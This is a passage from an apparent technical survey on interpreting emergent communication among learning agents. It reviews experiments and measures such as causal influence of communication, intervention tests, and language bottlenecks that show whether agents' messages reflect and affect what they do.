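In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) found the same drift away from the input with a newer vision network than those of 2018. They also found that topographic similarity correlated strongly with how closely the two agents agreed. A code with high topographic similarity may therefore reflect an agreement about features that people would not recognize.

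### What the training game rewards

In *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024), Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues explain mathematically why success in such games guarantees so little. They compare discrimination games, in which the receiver picks the target from several candidates, with reconstruction games, in which it must reproduce the target from the message alone. The loss in a reconstruction game is the squared distance between the receiver's answer and the target.

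They call a code semantically consistent if two inputs with the same message are, on average, more alike than two inputs chosen at random. If X is the input and m the message, this means

E[Var(X | m)] < Var(X),

so knowing the message must reduce the variance of the input at least a little.

One of the proofs uses a small example. The input is one of twelve equally likely numbers, from 1 to 6 and from −1 to −6, and the sender has six messages. One possible code gives each number the same message as its opposite. Another pairs neighbours, such as 1 with 2 and −5 with −6.

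| Numbers that share a message | Success at picking the target from two candidates | Mean squared error in reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 92% | 15.2 |
| Neighbours | 92% | 0.25 |

In the discrimination game, the receiver has to guess only when both candidates have the same message. This happens in one round out of six under either code, so the two are equally good, and no code with six messages does better. In the reconstruction game, if the receiver learns that the number is 5 or −5, its best answer is 0, the same as with no message. The code of opposites therefore has an error of 15.2, the full variance of the input, so it is not semantically consistent.

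In general, a sender in a discrimination game with two candidates does best by minimizing

Σ p(m)²,

where p(m) is how often it sends message m. This sum depends only on how often the sender uses each message, and the inputs behind a message make no difference to it. A random assignment of inputs to messages is optimal as long as all messages are equally common. In a reconstruction game, the sender does best by minimizing

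Σ p(m) Var(X | m),

which rewards it for giving similar inputs the same message. Ben Zion and colleagues proved that every optimal code for reconstruction is semantically consistent, provided that the sender is capable of at least one such code.

Both results assume that the receiver can learn any function. A real network would have difficulty memorizing an arbitrary list of inputs for each message, which may lead to more orderly codes. The discrimination result also assumes that the game draws the wrong candidates independently of the target, and it shows only that inconsistent codes can be optimal, not that training will produce them.

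In experiments, the discrimination game produced less consistent codes than the reconstruction game, but they were not arbitrary. The researchers trained agents on pictures of coloured shapes, then measured the variance among pictures that received the same message. This variance was 48% lower than with shuffled messages in the reconstruction game, and 18% lower in the discrimination game. The discrimination agents found the target among 41 candidates 62% of the time, compared with 32% for the reconstruction agents.

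Reconstruction doesn't guarantee human concepts either, because the proof measures similarity by the distance between inputs. Suppose the corridor agent had to reconstruct an image in which the coloured wall fills most of the frame and the key covers a few pixels. With only two messages, it would do best to report the wall's colour, which doesn't affect the task. Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge that distance between raw pixels may be a poor measure of meaning, and suggest using the features of a trained network instead.

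The choice of wrong candidates also influences the code. When the researchers ran a discrimination game with handwritten digits in which the wrong candidates always showed a different digit from the target, messages matched digits much better than in the ordinary game. The theory predicts a worse match if the wrong candidates always show the same digit as the target, because the sender then has to describe differences within a category. The digit result fits Levy and colleagues' finding that codes were easiest to translate when the wrong photographs came from other categories.

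### Changing what the agents see

If agents exploit details of one particular image, an obvious remedy is to give the speaker and the listener different views of it. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) used no human labels to train agents to pick a photograph out of 128. In some training runs, the researchers cropped, recoloured and blurred each agent's copy separately. The agents described below had separate vision networks, and picking at random would succeed 0.8% of the time.

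| Copies during training | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Altered separately | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |

Altering the copies eliminated communication about noise but also reduced accuracy on photographs. The agents trained on identical copies scored higher on every ordinary test, so choosing between the two codes by accuracy would have favored the one that worked on noise.

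Failing on noise rules out only the crudest alternatives to a code about objects. Each alteration makes particular features unreliable, and designers have to choose which. Random changes of colour would probably stop an agent from treating "yellow" as the mark of a key, but designers would first have to suspect that the agent relies on colour. Changing colours would also be a mistake in a task where colour matters, such as picking ripe fruit.

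In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, Mihai and Hare (2021) found that adding noise to the sender's picture mainly made the game harder, while rotating it made the messages more informative about the objects shown. When they cropped, rotated and recoloured the two agents' pictures independently, agents that learned vision from scratch conveyed about as much information about objects as agents that relied on a network trained with human labels.

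Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, changed the game so that the sender has to describe a set of objects. They point out that if the target is a single blue circle, an observer can't be sure whether a message means "blue" or "blue circle". If the targets are a blue circle, a blue square and a blue triangle, shape no longer identifies them.

Mu and Goodman compared three games with pictures of shapes. In the reference game, all targets were copies of one object. In the set game, the targets were different examples of one concept, such as ten different red triangles. In the concept game, the sender and receiver also saw different examples from each other. Concepts in the last two games could be as broad as "blue" or as complex as "blue or rectangle". They measured how well messages matched concepts using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a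 match no better than chance and 1 for a perfect match.

| Game | Accuracy on familiar concepts | Accuracy on new concepts | Match between messages and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 97% | 98% | 0.04 |
| Set | 92% | 87% | 0.59 |
| Concept | 88% | 75% | 0.66 |

The reference game again had the best accuracy (chance is 50%) and the least readable code. Its senders used many different messages for red triangles, while senders in the concept game mostly used one sequence. With bird photographs, the games ranked in the same order, but even the concept game had a match of only 0.26.

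Larger sets made the codes more systematic in both the set game and the concept game, with shapes and with birds. With a single target, giving the two agents separate pictures helped for birds but not for shapes. But sets help only if their members differ in the features that don't matter. With a set of ten yellow keys, "key" and "yellow" would be as hard to separate as with one.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tried to prevent the drift by penalizing low RSA scores during training, both between the two agents and between each agent and the input. The agents stayed close to the input and communicated just as successfully. But they did no better on pairs of pictures that show the same things in different relations, such as a tree that smashed into a car and a car that smashed into a tree. Because the input was the output of a vision network, the penalty ties the agents to that network's similarities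 between images. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that it is difficult to know which concepts these similarities contain.

### Success with opposite interpretations

Agents can also succeed without agreeing with each other. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which a sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal to a receiver, who opens or closes a switch. Each colour has one correct action. Both agents learn whether they succeeded, but the sender never sees the action and the receiver never sees the light. The agents take turns in each role.

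Suppose the correct action is to open the switch for red and close it for green. Two agents can then settle on the following code:

| Sender | Meaning of A when sent | Receiver's response to A |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | red | second agent opens the switch |
| Second agent | green | first agent closes the switch |

When the agents use B the other way round, every exchange succeeds. But each agent responds to A by doing the opposite of what it needs its partner to do when it sends A.

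In 1,000 runs with two agents, the average reward reached 1, the maximum on a scale from −1 to 1. In about 40% of the runs, the sender would almost always have responded to its own signal as the receiver did, and in another 40% it would almost never have done so. An observer who tracked only success could not have told these runs apart. When a third agent joined, the pairs with matching interpretations recovered full success, but those with opposite interpretations did not. After another 10,000 rounds, the average reward over all runs was only 0.80.

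Groups that started with three agents almost always developed a shared interpretation when every agent interacted with every other. If the third agent responds correctly to signals from both the first and the second, those two must mean the same thing by A. The same holds for every other pair of senders, so all three must agree. When two of the three agents could not interact with each other, the opposite interpretations returned.

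This explains how two agents can communicate almost perfectly with each other but fail to communicate with copies of themselves, as in the experiments of Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues. But adding partners solves only this problem. Three agents could all use A for yellow things while an observer believes that A means "key".

### Testing with a grey key

An observer can tell two readings apart by independently varying features that always occurred together in training. For the yellow keys, this means showing the agent a grey key and a yellow ball, with everything else unchanged.

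| What A could mean | Grey key | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|
| "Key" | A | no A |
| "Yellow" | no A | A |
| "Yellow key" | no A | no A |
| "Key or yellow thing" | A | A |

All four rules fit the training data perfectly, and two new objects are enough to tell them apart. But the number of rules grows quickly as features are added. If every key is also made of metal and nothing else is, there are six new combinations of the three features and 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. In practice, an observer has to choose which features to vary, as with probes.

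The agent may also have no consistent rule for objects it has never encountered. If it sends A for some grey keys and not for others, neither "key" nor "yellow" is a good translation. Even if it treats all grey keys the same way, another agent with the same training and equal success might have generalized differently, since nothing in training rewarded one rule over the other.

Even in the two-cell corridor, it is easy to miss that two features always occur together. The key is on the floor exactly when the agent isn't holding it, so the message that looked like "no key" could just as well mean "there is a key to fetch". An observer could find out which meaning is right by removing the key from the corridor, or by leaving a second one on the floor after the agent has picked up the first.

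## Do the messages affect what the agents do?

An observer can learn from a grey key what a message stands for, but not whether any other agent acts on it. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Ryan Lowe and four colleagues distinguish two conditions for communication. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if it behaves differently after receiving some message from another agent than after receiving a blank. Nearly every agent with a message channel meets both conditions at least slightly, so researchers measure how strongly it meets them.

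Matching messages to states, as in the dictionaries and scores described earlier, tests only signaling. Lowe and colleagues reviewed the measures then in use and found just one designed to detect listening.

### Measuring each side

Speaker consistency is a measure of signaling. It is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))],

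where the sum runs over all actions a and messages m, and the probabilities come from counting how often each pair occurs. In the two-cell corridor, the agent that reports "key" or "no key" scores 1 bit, because each of its four actions occurs with only one of the two messages. An agent that reported the wall's colour would score 0, since the colour has no bearing on its actions. Its messages would still depend perfectly on what it observes, so a low score does not rule out signaling.

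*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "speaker consistency" differently, to mean the similarity between messages about the same type of event. An agent that always sent the same message would get a perfect score on this measure and 0 on the other.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) introduced instantaneous coordination, then the only measure of listening. It is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's next action, pooled over many games, and this pooling can hide listening. Suppose a speaker always truthfully announces its next action, and the listener always plays its best reply, which is to copy that action in half of the games and do the opposite in the rest. In the pooled log, each message is followed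 by each reply equally often, so the score is 0, even though the message determines the reply in every game.

Lowe and colleagues therefore proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC), which measures the effect of messages within each game before averaging. The one-step version works as follows:

1. Generate a new game and record what each agent observes.
2. For every possible message m, record the speaker's probability of sending it, p(m).
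3. Give m to the listener, keep its observation fixed, and record the probability of each action, p(a | m).
4. Multiply the two to get p(a, m) = p(a | m) p(m), and add up over messages to get p(a).
5. Put these probabilities into the mutual information formula above, and average the results over many games.

For example, suppose in one game the speaker is equally likely to send A or B, and the listener opens the door with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. The influence is then 0.53 bits. If the listener opened the door with the same probability after both messages, the influence would be 0.

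Weighting messages by p(m) can hide how the listener would react to messages the speaker doesn't send. If the speaker is certain to send A in this game, B gets a weight of 0 and the measured influence is 0, however strongly the listener would react to B. An observer who wants to detect such reactions can give every message the same weight instead.

### Messages that predicted actions but had almost no effect

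Lowe and colleagues tried these measures on very simple games. Two agents each choose one of two actions at the same time, and each agent has a payoff table that lists its reward for every combination of actions. The agents' interests only partly agree. Both agents see both tables, and each sends one of four messages before they act.

When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. The researchers then drew new payoffs for each round, which made the partner's action harder to predict. Speaker consistency rose to 0.202 in natural-log units, compared with 0.001 for random messages and a maximum of 0.693 for two actions. Context independence was also higher than for random messages, and in a plot of two agents' policies, one appeared to announce its next action.

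But the messages had almost no influence on the other agent. The reported CIC averaged 1.408. By the formula, an ignored message should score 0, but the reported values start at 1.386, the natural logarithm of the number of possible messages (four). Only the 0.022 above this minimum measures influence, and it is about 3% of the most influence a message could have on a choice between two actions. In 89% of games, the CIC was within 2% of the minimum. With larger payoff tables, the excess was even smaller.

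The researchers also retrained the agents under three altered conditions. In the first, a random message replaced each real message before it arrived, so no real message could affect the partner or earn a reward. In the second, the layer that produces messages kept its random starting weights. In the third, each agent had separate networks for messages and actions.

| Training condition | Speaker consistency, 2×2 games | Speaker consistency, 8×8 games |
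|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before arrival | 0.198 | 0.597 |
| Message layer untrained | 0.171 | 0.686 |
| Separate message and action networks | 0.028 | 0.020 |

The agents' messages had come to match their actions, but not because this helped anyone, since scrambling the messages made no clear difference. The average reward in the 2×2 games was also about the same in all four conditions, between 1.39 and 1.43.

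The network's design caused this. In the normal condition, one network computes a set of features from the payoffs, and separate output layers use them to choose the action and the message. The action layer can only divide the features with straight boundaries, so training puts games that call for different actions on different sides of such a boundary. The message layer also divides the features with straight boundaries, so even with random weights it tends to send different messages for games on the two sides.

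The listeners had little reason to attend to the messages, because they could already see both payoff tables. Probes predicted the partner's action almost as well without the partner's message as with it. Results were similar for agents that played repeated rounds and remembered the last five. Their speaker consistency was 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks.

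Lowe and colleagues expect that this failure could happen wherever messages and actions share features, which is a frequent design in reinforcement learning. They do not claim that the failure is common.

### What an unused message can still reveal

A message can reveal what the speaker represents even if no listener uses it. The untrained message layer acts like a crude probe with random weights. It reads the same features as the action layer, so the refinement argument still applies. A speaker whose messages are ignored also gains nothing by being vague or exaggerating, unlike the biased senders in Crawford and Sobel's model.

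However, reward does nothing to keep such messages accurate. Later training could change the features or the message layer and make the messages less accurate without reducing performance, so an observer would have to keep checking them.

Messages from a separate network may reveal nothing about the network that acts. Despite the score of 0.028, a separate network could learn to announce the agent's actions correctly if its messages earned rewards. Even then, the two networks could group states differently in situations that training never covered. An observer therefore needs to know how well the messages match the agent's behaviour and which layers produce them.

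The questions about a channel call for different tests:

| Question | What to change | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Does the message reflect the speaker's representation? | The speaker's hidden state | The message |
| Does the listener use the message? | The message | The listener's action |
| Does the channel help with the task? | Whether the agents train with a channel | The reward |

### Changing the message

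The most direct way to test whether an agent responds to a message is to replace the message and keep everything else the same. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) reports this test in a treasure hunt with two agents. The finder can see which of four tunnels holds the treasure but can't reach it. The collector can reach the treasure but has to search for it. The finder sends one of five symbols at each step.

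The researchers first made communication more likely by adding two goals to training. One rewards the speaker for sending different messages in different situations, and the other rewards the listener for reacting to messages. Useful communication emerged in 94% of 50 runs with both goals, compared with 28% with neither. In a typical successful run, when the finder sent a particular symbol, the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel 75% of the time.

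That figure only shows signaling. To test listening, Eccles and colleagues overrode the channel after 100 steps and sent this symbol continuously. The collector reached the rightmost tunnel in an average of 36 steps, compared with 101 when it received the finder's own messages. So the symbol affected the collector as its correlation with the treasure suggested. Sending a different symbol continuously would have been a useful control, because any constant signal might make the collector search less.

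Silencing the channel can give misleading results if the listener has never received a blank message. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input, so blanks may disrupt the listener's behaviour even if the messages contained nothing useful. To find out whether the channel improves performance, they recommend training one set of agents with it and another without it. Eccles and colleagues instead made blanks familiar by also training the listener's network to predict its average behaviour when the messages are missing.

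Corrupting messages with random symbols carries a similar risk if some symbols are rare in normal use. A safer replacement is a real message that the same speaker sent in another episode. But even this can create an unfamiliar combination of message and observation, such as a message about a missing key when the listener can see the key.

Recent studies of language-model agents test several replacements for the original message. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) studies agents that exchange hidden-state vectors instead of words. It compares the message for the current test case with no message, a message for another case, and one the receiver generates itself. If a message for the wrong case helps as much as the right one, the benefit doesn't come from information about the current case. If the receiver's own message helps as much, the sender contributes nothing extra. *Cheap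 Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) replays the same decision under seven conditions, including unrelated text, no message, and text that the prompt attributes to the wrong agent.

If the listener has a memory, the experimenter must hold the memory's state fixed too. Otherwise, earlier events might influence both the message and the reply, and make them look connected. Jaques and colleagues include this state among the conditions they hold constant when they calculate influence.

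Averages over a whole episode can also mislead. In two games about collecting apples, Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing others through messages. An agent's influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of steps, and the listeners' next actions clearly matched the messages only in those steps. Similarly, the Pong players that Wolff and colleagues studied relied on messages at a few sensitive steps.

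Agents may also communicate outside the message channel. In a version of their experiment without explicit messages, Jaques and colleagues found an agent that moved only when it was going for an apple. Another agent could tell from these movements whether there were apples beyond its own field of view. Silencing the message channel in such a case would have no effect, so an observer might wrongly conclude that the agents were not communicating.

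Finally, a listener may respond to the presence of a message without distinguishing its content. Suppose an agent moves to the right whenever it receives a symbol and stays put after silence. It passes the basic test of positive listening, even though it treats every symbol the same way. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, therefore define sensitivity as the number of alternative messages that would have changed the listener's action. If the possible messages are five symbols and silence, this agent's sensitivity to any symbol is 1, because only silence would have changed its action.

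### Changing the speaker's hidden state

To find out what produced a message, an experimenter can change the speaker's hidden state and watch the message. Replacing messages doesn't show this. Allchin's method of editing activations works for messages as well as actions. In the corridor, the experimenter would shift the activations from "no key" towards "key held" and check whether the message changes too.

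Observing the agent's action as well as its message shows whether the two depend on the same information. If the edit changes both, the message reflects information that also guides the agent's behaviour. If only the message changes, the agent may choose its actions from information stored elsewhere. The same may be true when an agent states its reasons in human language.

Unfamiliar input can cause false alarms here too. A large edit may produce activations that never occur in normal operation, and the message may change because the network is malfunctioning. One control is to make an equally large edit in a random direction. Another is to copy in activations recorded when the agent actually held the key.

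### Agents that report a changing state

Messages are more likely to affect what an agent does when the agent lacks the information they carry. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) found this with language-model agents that use tools. It kept everything before a decision the same and varied whether a message arrived. The effects differed sharply depending on what the acting agent needed to know.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a task in which agents need messages to succeed. Each of two agents has a private number, 0, 1 or 2, which it sees only at the first of ten steps. At every step, it must choose one action based on its own number and another based on its partner's. It can send one of six symbols or stay silent, and sending a symbol carries a small penalty. Agents chose the partner-dependent action correctly 91% of the time when they could exchange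 messages and 33% of the time, no better than guessing, when they could not.

In one version, an agent's number could change at the third or fourth step, after the agent had reported the old one. Only that agent saw the new number. The researchers compared paired episodes with and without a change. On a clean channel, a change raised the sender's probability of speaking at that step from 0.38 to 0.91.

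After the partner's number was updated, the receiver's actions shifted to fit the new one. Wu and Xiao measured this shift by subtracting how closely the actions fitted the old number from how closely they fitted the new one. Two steps after the update, the difference was +0.867 on a clean channel and +0.590 when noise replaced a quarter of the symbols. It was positive in all five training runs under both conditions. The receiver could not see its partner's number, so its information about the change must have come through the messages.

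The researchers also tested the update itself by replacing it on the way to the receiver:

| What the receiver got instead of the update | Loss of accuracy, clean channel | Loss of accuracy, noisy channel |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.387 | 0.353 |
| The sender's message from another episode | 0.251 | 0.229 |
| The sender's previous message, about the old number | 0.137 | 0.102 |

These results are direct evidence of listening, although the last loss on the noisy channel was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Surprisingly, the outdated message did the least damage. If the agents used one fixed symbol for each number, we would expect it to be among the most harmful, so their codes may be more complicated. The results also don't establish that an update is more useful than an ordinary message, because the comparison with episodes in which nothing changed was inconclusive.

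Wu and Xiao call such self-reports "consciousness-relevant" but say they do not claim the agents are conscious. They measured when agents spoke, what the agents' networks encoded, and how partners responded. These measurements support the conclusion that the agents learned to track and report a variable of their own, which a system could do without conscious experience.

Even messages that clearly affected the receiver conveyed only a small part of what the sender represented. In the version where the numbers stayed the same, probes identified an agent's own number from its hidden state with 100% accuracy at every step. But a single message carried only about a tenth of the information needed to identify that number, partly because the penalty for speaking encouraged agents to stay silent.

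## Does training agents on human language make their representations readable?

Designers can build human language into an agent instead of decoding the messages that agents invent. Some give the agent instructions or train it to describe what it sees, hoping that its activations will come to correspond to the words. Others put a description between the environment and the policy, so that the agent can act only on the information in the description.

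### Instructions affect what a network keeps

In *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the grey key". In the simpler of their two settings, a single room holds eight objects, each with a type and a colour. Their network learned by predicting the next action in a million successful runs by a scripted agent, not from rewards.

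A "blindfolded" version of the network received the instruction, the first layout of the room and the actions so far, but no later layouts, so it could only work out where the agent was by keeping track of the moves. This proved too hard to learn, so half the time in training the network also saw the last layout before the agent reached its goal. In testing it saw only the first layout. The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the current layout from the network's activations, and repeated the experiment with networks that had never received instructions.

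| What the probe predicts | Repeating the first layout | Untrained network | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's location | 7.4 | 10.2 | 88.1 | 99.5 |
| Object types, whole board | 82.2 | 24.4 | 44.3 | 64.4 |
| Object colours, whole board | 80.1 | 19.7 | 21.4 | 67.4 |
| Object types next to the agent | 39.8 | 47.8 | 62.0 | 75.2 |
| Object colours next to the agent | 23.2 | 31.8 | 40.9 | 75.1 |

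The location scores are percentages of correct answers. The other scores are mean average precision, which gives every type or colour equal weight, so a probe can't score well by predicting that every cell is empty.

The network clearly tracked the agent's location but kept a less complete record of the objects. Because most objects never move, copying the initial layout would score 82.2 on object types across the whole board, compared with the probe's 64.4. The network had been given that layout, but the probe could no longer recover all of it. Near the agent, the probe did far better than copying.

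Instructions made the largest difference to colour. Without them, the probe's score for colours across the board was 21.4, barely above the 19.7 for an untrained network. Yun and colleagues attribute this to types and colours occurring only in the instructions, but the layouts they fed to the network also list the type and colour of every object. A simpler explanation is that colour was irrelevant to the network's task until an instruction specified which object to find. If so, the words themselves may not matter, because an arbitrary code number for each target would also have made colour relevant. The study does not include that comparison.

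Another experiment isolates the effect of the words somewhat better. The room's layout was always the same and the networks never saw it, so only the instructions could supply the names of types and colours. Adding instructions raised the probe's score for nearby types from 55.8 to 61.3 and for nearby colours from 42.4 to 45.1. The gain for colours was only slightly larger than the gain for the agent's location, which rose from 44.0 to 46.2.

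The network also kept information about nearby objects and discarded information about distant ones, a distinction that no instruction mentions. In the version that saw every layout, the score for colours across the board fell from 78.7 for activations before the main layers to 48.5 for activations after them, while the score for colours next to the agent barely changed (84.7 to 83.4). Someone who used the vocabulary of the instructions to predict the network's abstraction would expect types and colours, and would miss the role of distance.

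Instructions can make a network retain the features they name, but they don't make its activations readable. The researchers still had to choose the features and use a probe for each one.

### Agents that learn to describe what they see

Designers can go further and train the agent to produce descriptions. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues did this with teams of agents in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In one of their five tasks, four predators search a grid for two prey, and each predator sees only the five-by-five area around it. A hand-written rule, which the researchers call an oracle, turns each observation into a short description such as "Prey North". The whole vocabulary for this task is "Prey", "Center" and the four compass directions.

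While the agents learn to hunt, they learn to reproduce the oracle's descriptions and to match descriptions with observations. They send each other the descriptions they generate. Training on all these goals adjusts the part of the network that encodes what the agent sees, so learning language can change the features the agent uses to choose its actions.

To see whether the representations had become more orderly, the researchers collected observations, labelled each with the oracle's description, and examined the 16 numbers from which the agent generates its message. They compared these numbers with the messages of agents that had invented a code of four numbers. Those agents were not entirely free to choose their code, because training also pulled each message towards a language model's encoding of the oracle's description.

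The comparison uses the silhouette score, which measures how well a set of labels matches the clusters in some data. For each point i, let a be its average distance to the other points with the same label. Let b be its average distance to the points of the nearest other label. Then

s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 when each label has a tight cluster of its own, around 0 when the clusters overlap, and negative when points lie closer to another label's cluster than to their own. The agents that learned human words scored 0.59, and those with the invented code scored 0.06. A point with a score of 0.59 is about 2.4 times as far from the nearest other group as from its own group. At 0.06, the two distances are nearly equal.

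The clusters also formed a kind of map, with "Prey South East" between "Prey South" and "Prey East", and "Center" in the middle. Toquebiau and colleagues found this arrangement in every run and attribute it to the interaction of language and policy training. The vocabulary may explain part of it, since "South East" shares a word with each of its neighbours.

These tidy clusters are weak evidence about the agent's state abstraction, because the oracle supplied both the training targets and the labels. The 16 numbers feed directly into the part of the network that must produce the oracle's description, so training tends to group them by description. The value of 0.06 shows only that the invented code does not follow the oracle's categories. The code could be organized in some other way, like the corridor code, which scored badly until the analyst changed the list of features.

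The clusters also can't show what determines the agent's actions, because the policy takes as input the encoded observation from one stage earlier and the team's messages, not these 16 numbers. A corridor agent's speaking branch could separate red and blue walls perfectly, and score close to 1, even if the walls had no effect on its actions.

The researchers also plotted activations at two earlier points. After the first layers, the networks with human words and with the invented code looked similar, and neither was organized mainly by the oracle's labels. At the end of the observation encoder, which the policy does read, the network trained on human words was visibly better sorted by description. This second comparison is more relevant than the headline figure, but it is based on plots without scores.

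Ablations give better evidence that language training affects the policy. Agents that learned to describe their observations but never exchanged messages caught prey more efficiently than agents that did neither. The features the policy uses must have changed, though the experiment doesn't identify how. A direct test would shift an agent's activations from "Prey North" to "Prey South" and check whether the agent turns round.

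Toquebiau and colleagues tested how listeners respond to messages by putting trained agents in an empty grid and inserting messages by hand. After a message that a prey was in the north, the agents moved north more often than without a message. The effect of "Prey West" was less clear, partly because these agents already tended to go west. The words therefore influence listeners roughly in line with their ordinary meaning.

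Human words also let an observer use one dictionary for all the agents, instead of a separate one for each invented code. When the researchers formed teams from agents that had trained separately, those using human words still performed best, with only a moderate drop in success.

But the dictionary contains only what the researchers put in it, and they deliberately restricted it to things that matter for the task. If a predator learned to wait in corners because prey get trapped there, it would have no word for a corner, so its messages would remain accurate but leave out what it had learned.

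### Human and invented words as guides for exploration

Descriptions can also shape an agent's learning without becoming part of its network. When rewards are rare, researchers often add a bonus for reaching new situations. They must then decide which situations count as new, which amounts to choosing a state abstraction. If every new cell or wall colour counts, an agent can collect bonuses for a long time without touching the key.

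Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, used descriptions to make this decision. Their environments supply true but often useless messages about what has just happened, such as that the agent has opened a door. One of their two methods adds the bonus

max(N(ℓₜ) − αN(ℓₜ₋₁), 0),

where ℓₜ is the description at time t, N estimates how unfamiliar it is, and α sets how much the previous description's novelty counts. The agent receives the bonus only the first time a description appears in an episode. All states with the same description count as the same situation. In the other method, a "teacher" network picks descriptions as goals for the agent, and earns most by choosing goals that are difficult but achievable.

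Across 13 tasks, the method with a teacher scored 47% higher than a version whose goals were not in words, and the method with a bonus scored 85% higher than its counterpart, even though most of the messages were irrelevant. In the grid-world tasks, agents needed only 6 to 12 of the 652 possible messages to reach a solution.

Mu and colleagues then replaced each message with an arbitrary number, so that "go to the red door" became 1 and "go to the blue door" became 2. This preserves the grouping of states but removes any similarity between the messages. The method with a bonus did about as well as before, but the method with a teacher did 32% better with real words, presumably because an agent that can reach a yellow door has already learned some of what it needs to reach a red one. They conclude that language helps in these tasks mainly because it abstracts over states.

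An invented code should then work too, if it groups states sensibly. Denamganaï tested this in *EReLELA* (2024) by letting agents develop a code in referential games and using its messages as the abstraction for exploration. The resulting agent performed about as well as agents guided by human language. An abstraction can therefore be useful for learning without being readable, and an agent's success with human descriptions is not evidence that it has adopted human concepts.

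These methods leave a readable record of training. In one task, Mu and colleagues' teacher first proposed opening any door, then opening doors of particular colours, then picking up the key, and finally picking up the ball, which was the real goal. In another, it spent some time proposing that the agent throw stones at a minotaur, which doesn't work, before proposing goals that involved the magic wand. This record shows which goals the teacher selected as suitably difficult for the agent at each stage, but not how the agent's network groups states. In the grid-world tasks, agents trained with the bonus never received the descriptions as input, so their networks could have grouped the same states quite differently from the descriptions.

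### Letting a description choose what the agent sees

A description gives a much firmer basis for inference when the agent has to act on it. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, built a system of this kind for a simulated robot arm. A person gives a command such as "Bring me something to drink water out of", and the system works out which parts of the camera image the robot should see:

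1. It turns the image into a list of features in words, here the objects with their colours and positions.
2. A language model, GPT-4, decides which features are relevant to the command. For each of 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures, it answers whether the target could have that property.
3. The system turns the selected features back into an image. Pixels that belong to relevant objects become 1 and all others become 0.

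The robot learns to imitate demonstrations from these black-and-white masks. Its policy never receives the command, only a mask that depends on it.

With 10 to 50 demonstrations, policies trained this way succeeded more often than those trained on the full image and the command. They also did better when objects had new colours or an extra object appeared. When 18 people selected the relevant features by hand, the results were similar, but using GPT-4 took far less of their time.

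Anyone can inspect the abstraction by reading GPT-4's list. But the list contains what GPT-4 selected as relevant before the robot had learned anything. For a vowel "that has multiple colors on it", GPT-4 accepted plain yellow and plain dark green. The researchers' own list of correct answers is also incomplete, because for "a consonant with a warm color" it omits the letter T, which GPT-4 had included.

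Description errors matter more here than in a caption that someone reads afterwards, because the robot can't use anything the description omits. When Peng and colleagues tried the method on a real four-legged robot, most failures came from the captioning step, where the system detected an object but could not describe it properly. They also note that some features, such as relative position, are hard to put into words and therefore hard to preserve.

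### What the bottleneck guarantees

Let f be the function that turns the full state into the description or mask. If the policy receives nothing else about the state, and f(s) = f(s′), then it receives the same input in s and s′ and must have the same action probabilities in both states. The agent may merge some of the groups of states that f creates, but it can't split them.

An agent makes at least the distinctions that its messages express, and if it acts through a bottleneck, only the distinctions that pass through the bottleneck can influence its actions.

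Together, the two bounds can identify an agent's grouping exactly. In the two-cell corridor, messages and actions left 16 possible groupings, which differed only in how they treated wall colour. Now suppose the agent acts on a description that gives only its cell and whether it holds the key. This description separates four situations, and there are 15 ways to keep them apart or merge them. Since the agent takes a different action in each, it can't have merged any, so the observer can identify the one remaining grouping without a probe.

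A bottleneck also helps show which feature a policy uses when several always occur together, as when every key in training is yellow. If the mask shows outlines without colours, the policy can't be responding to yellow. It will treat a grey key of the same shape the same way if that key produces the same mask.

All this depends on the description being the policy's only source of information. Peng and colleagues also tried a variant that receives the original image alongside the mask. This removes the guarantee, because the policy can use anything in the image. The variant was also more robust than ordinary imitation, so good performance doesn't show whether a bottleneck is in place. The paper is inconsistent about which inputs the standard system receives. Its main text says the system uses only the mask, but its appendix describes a network that takes both.

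A bottleneck also does not determine how the agent uses the features it lets through. In one task, the robot has to sweep a block without touching a pan. Both objects are relevant, so they appear as 1s in the same mask, and the policy has to tell them apart by shape or position. The researchers placed objects at random, but if the pan had always been on the left in the demonstrations, the robot could have learned to avoid whatever is on the left. The list of relevant features would still be "block, pan", so it would give an observer no reason to suspect this.

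### A state written as text

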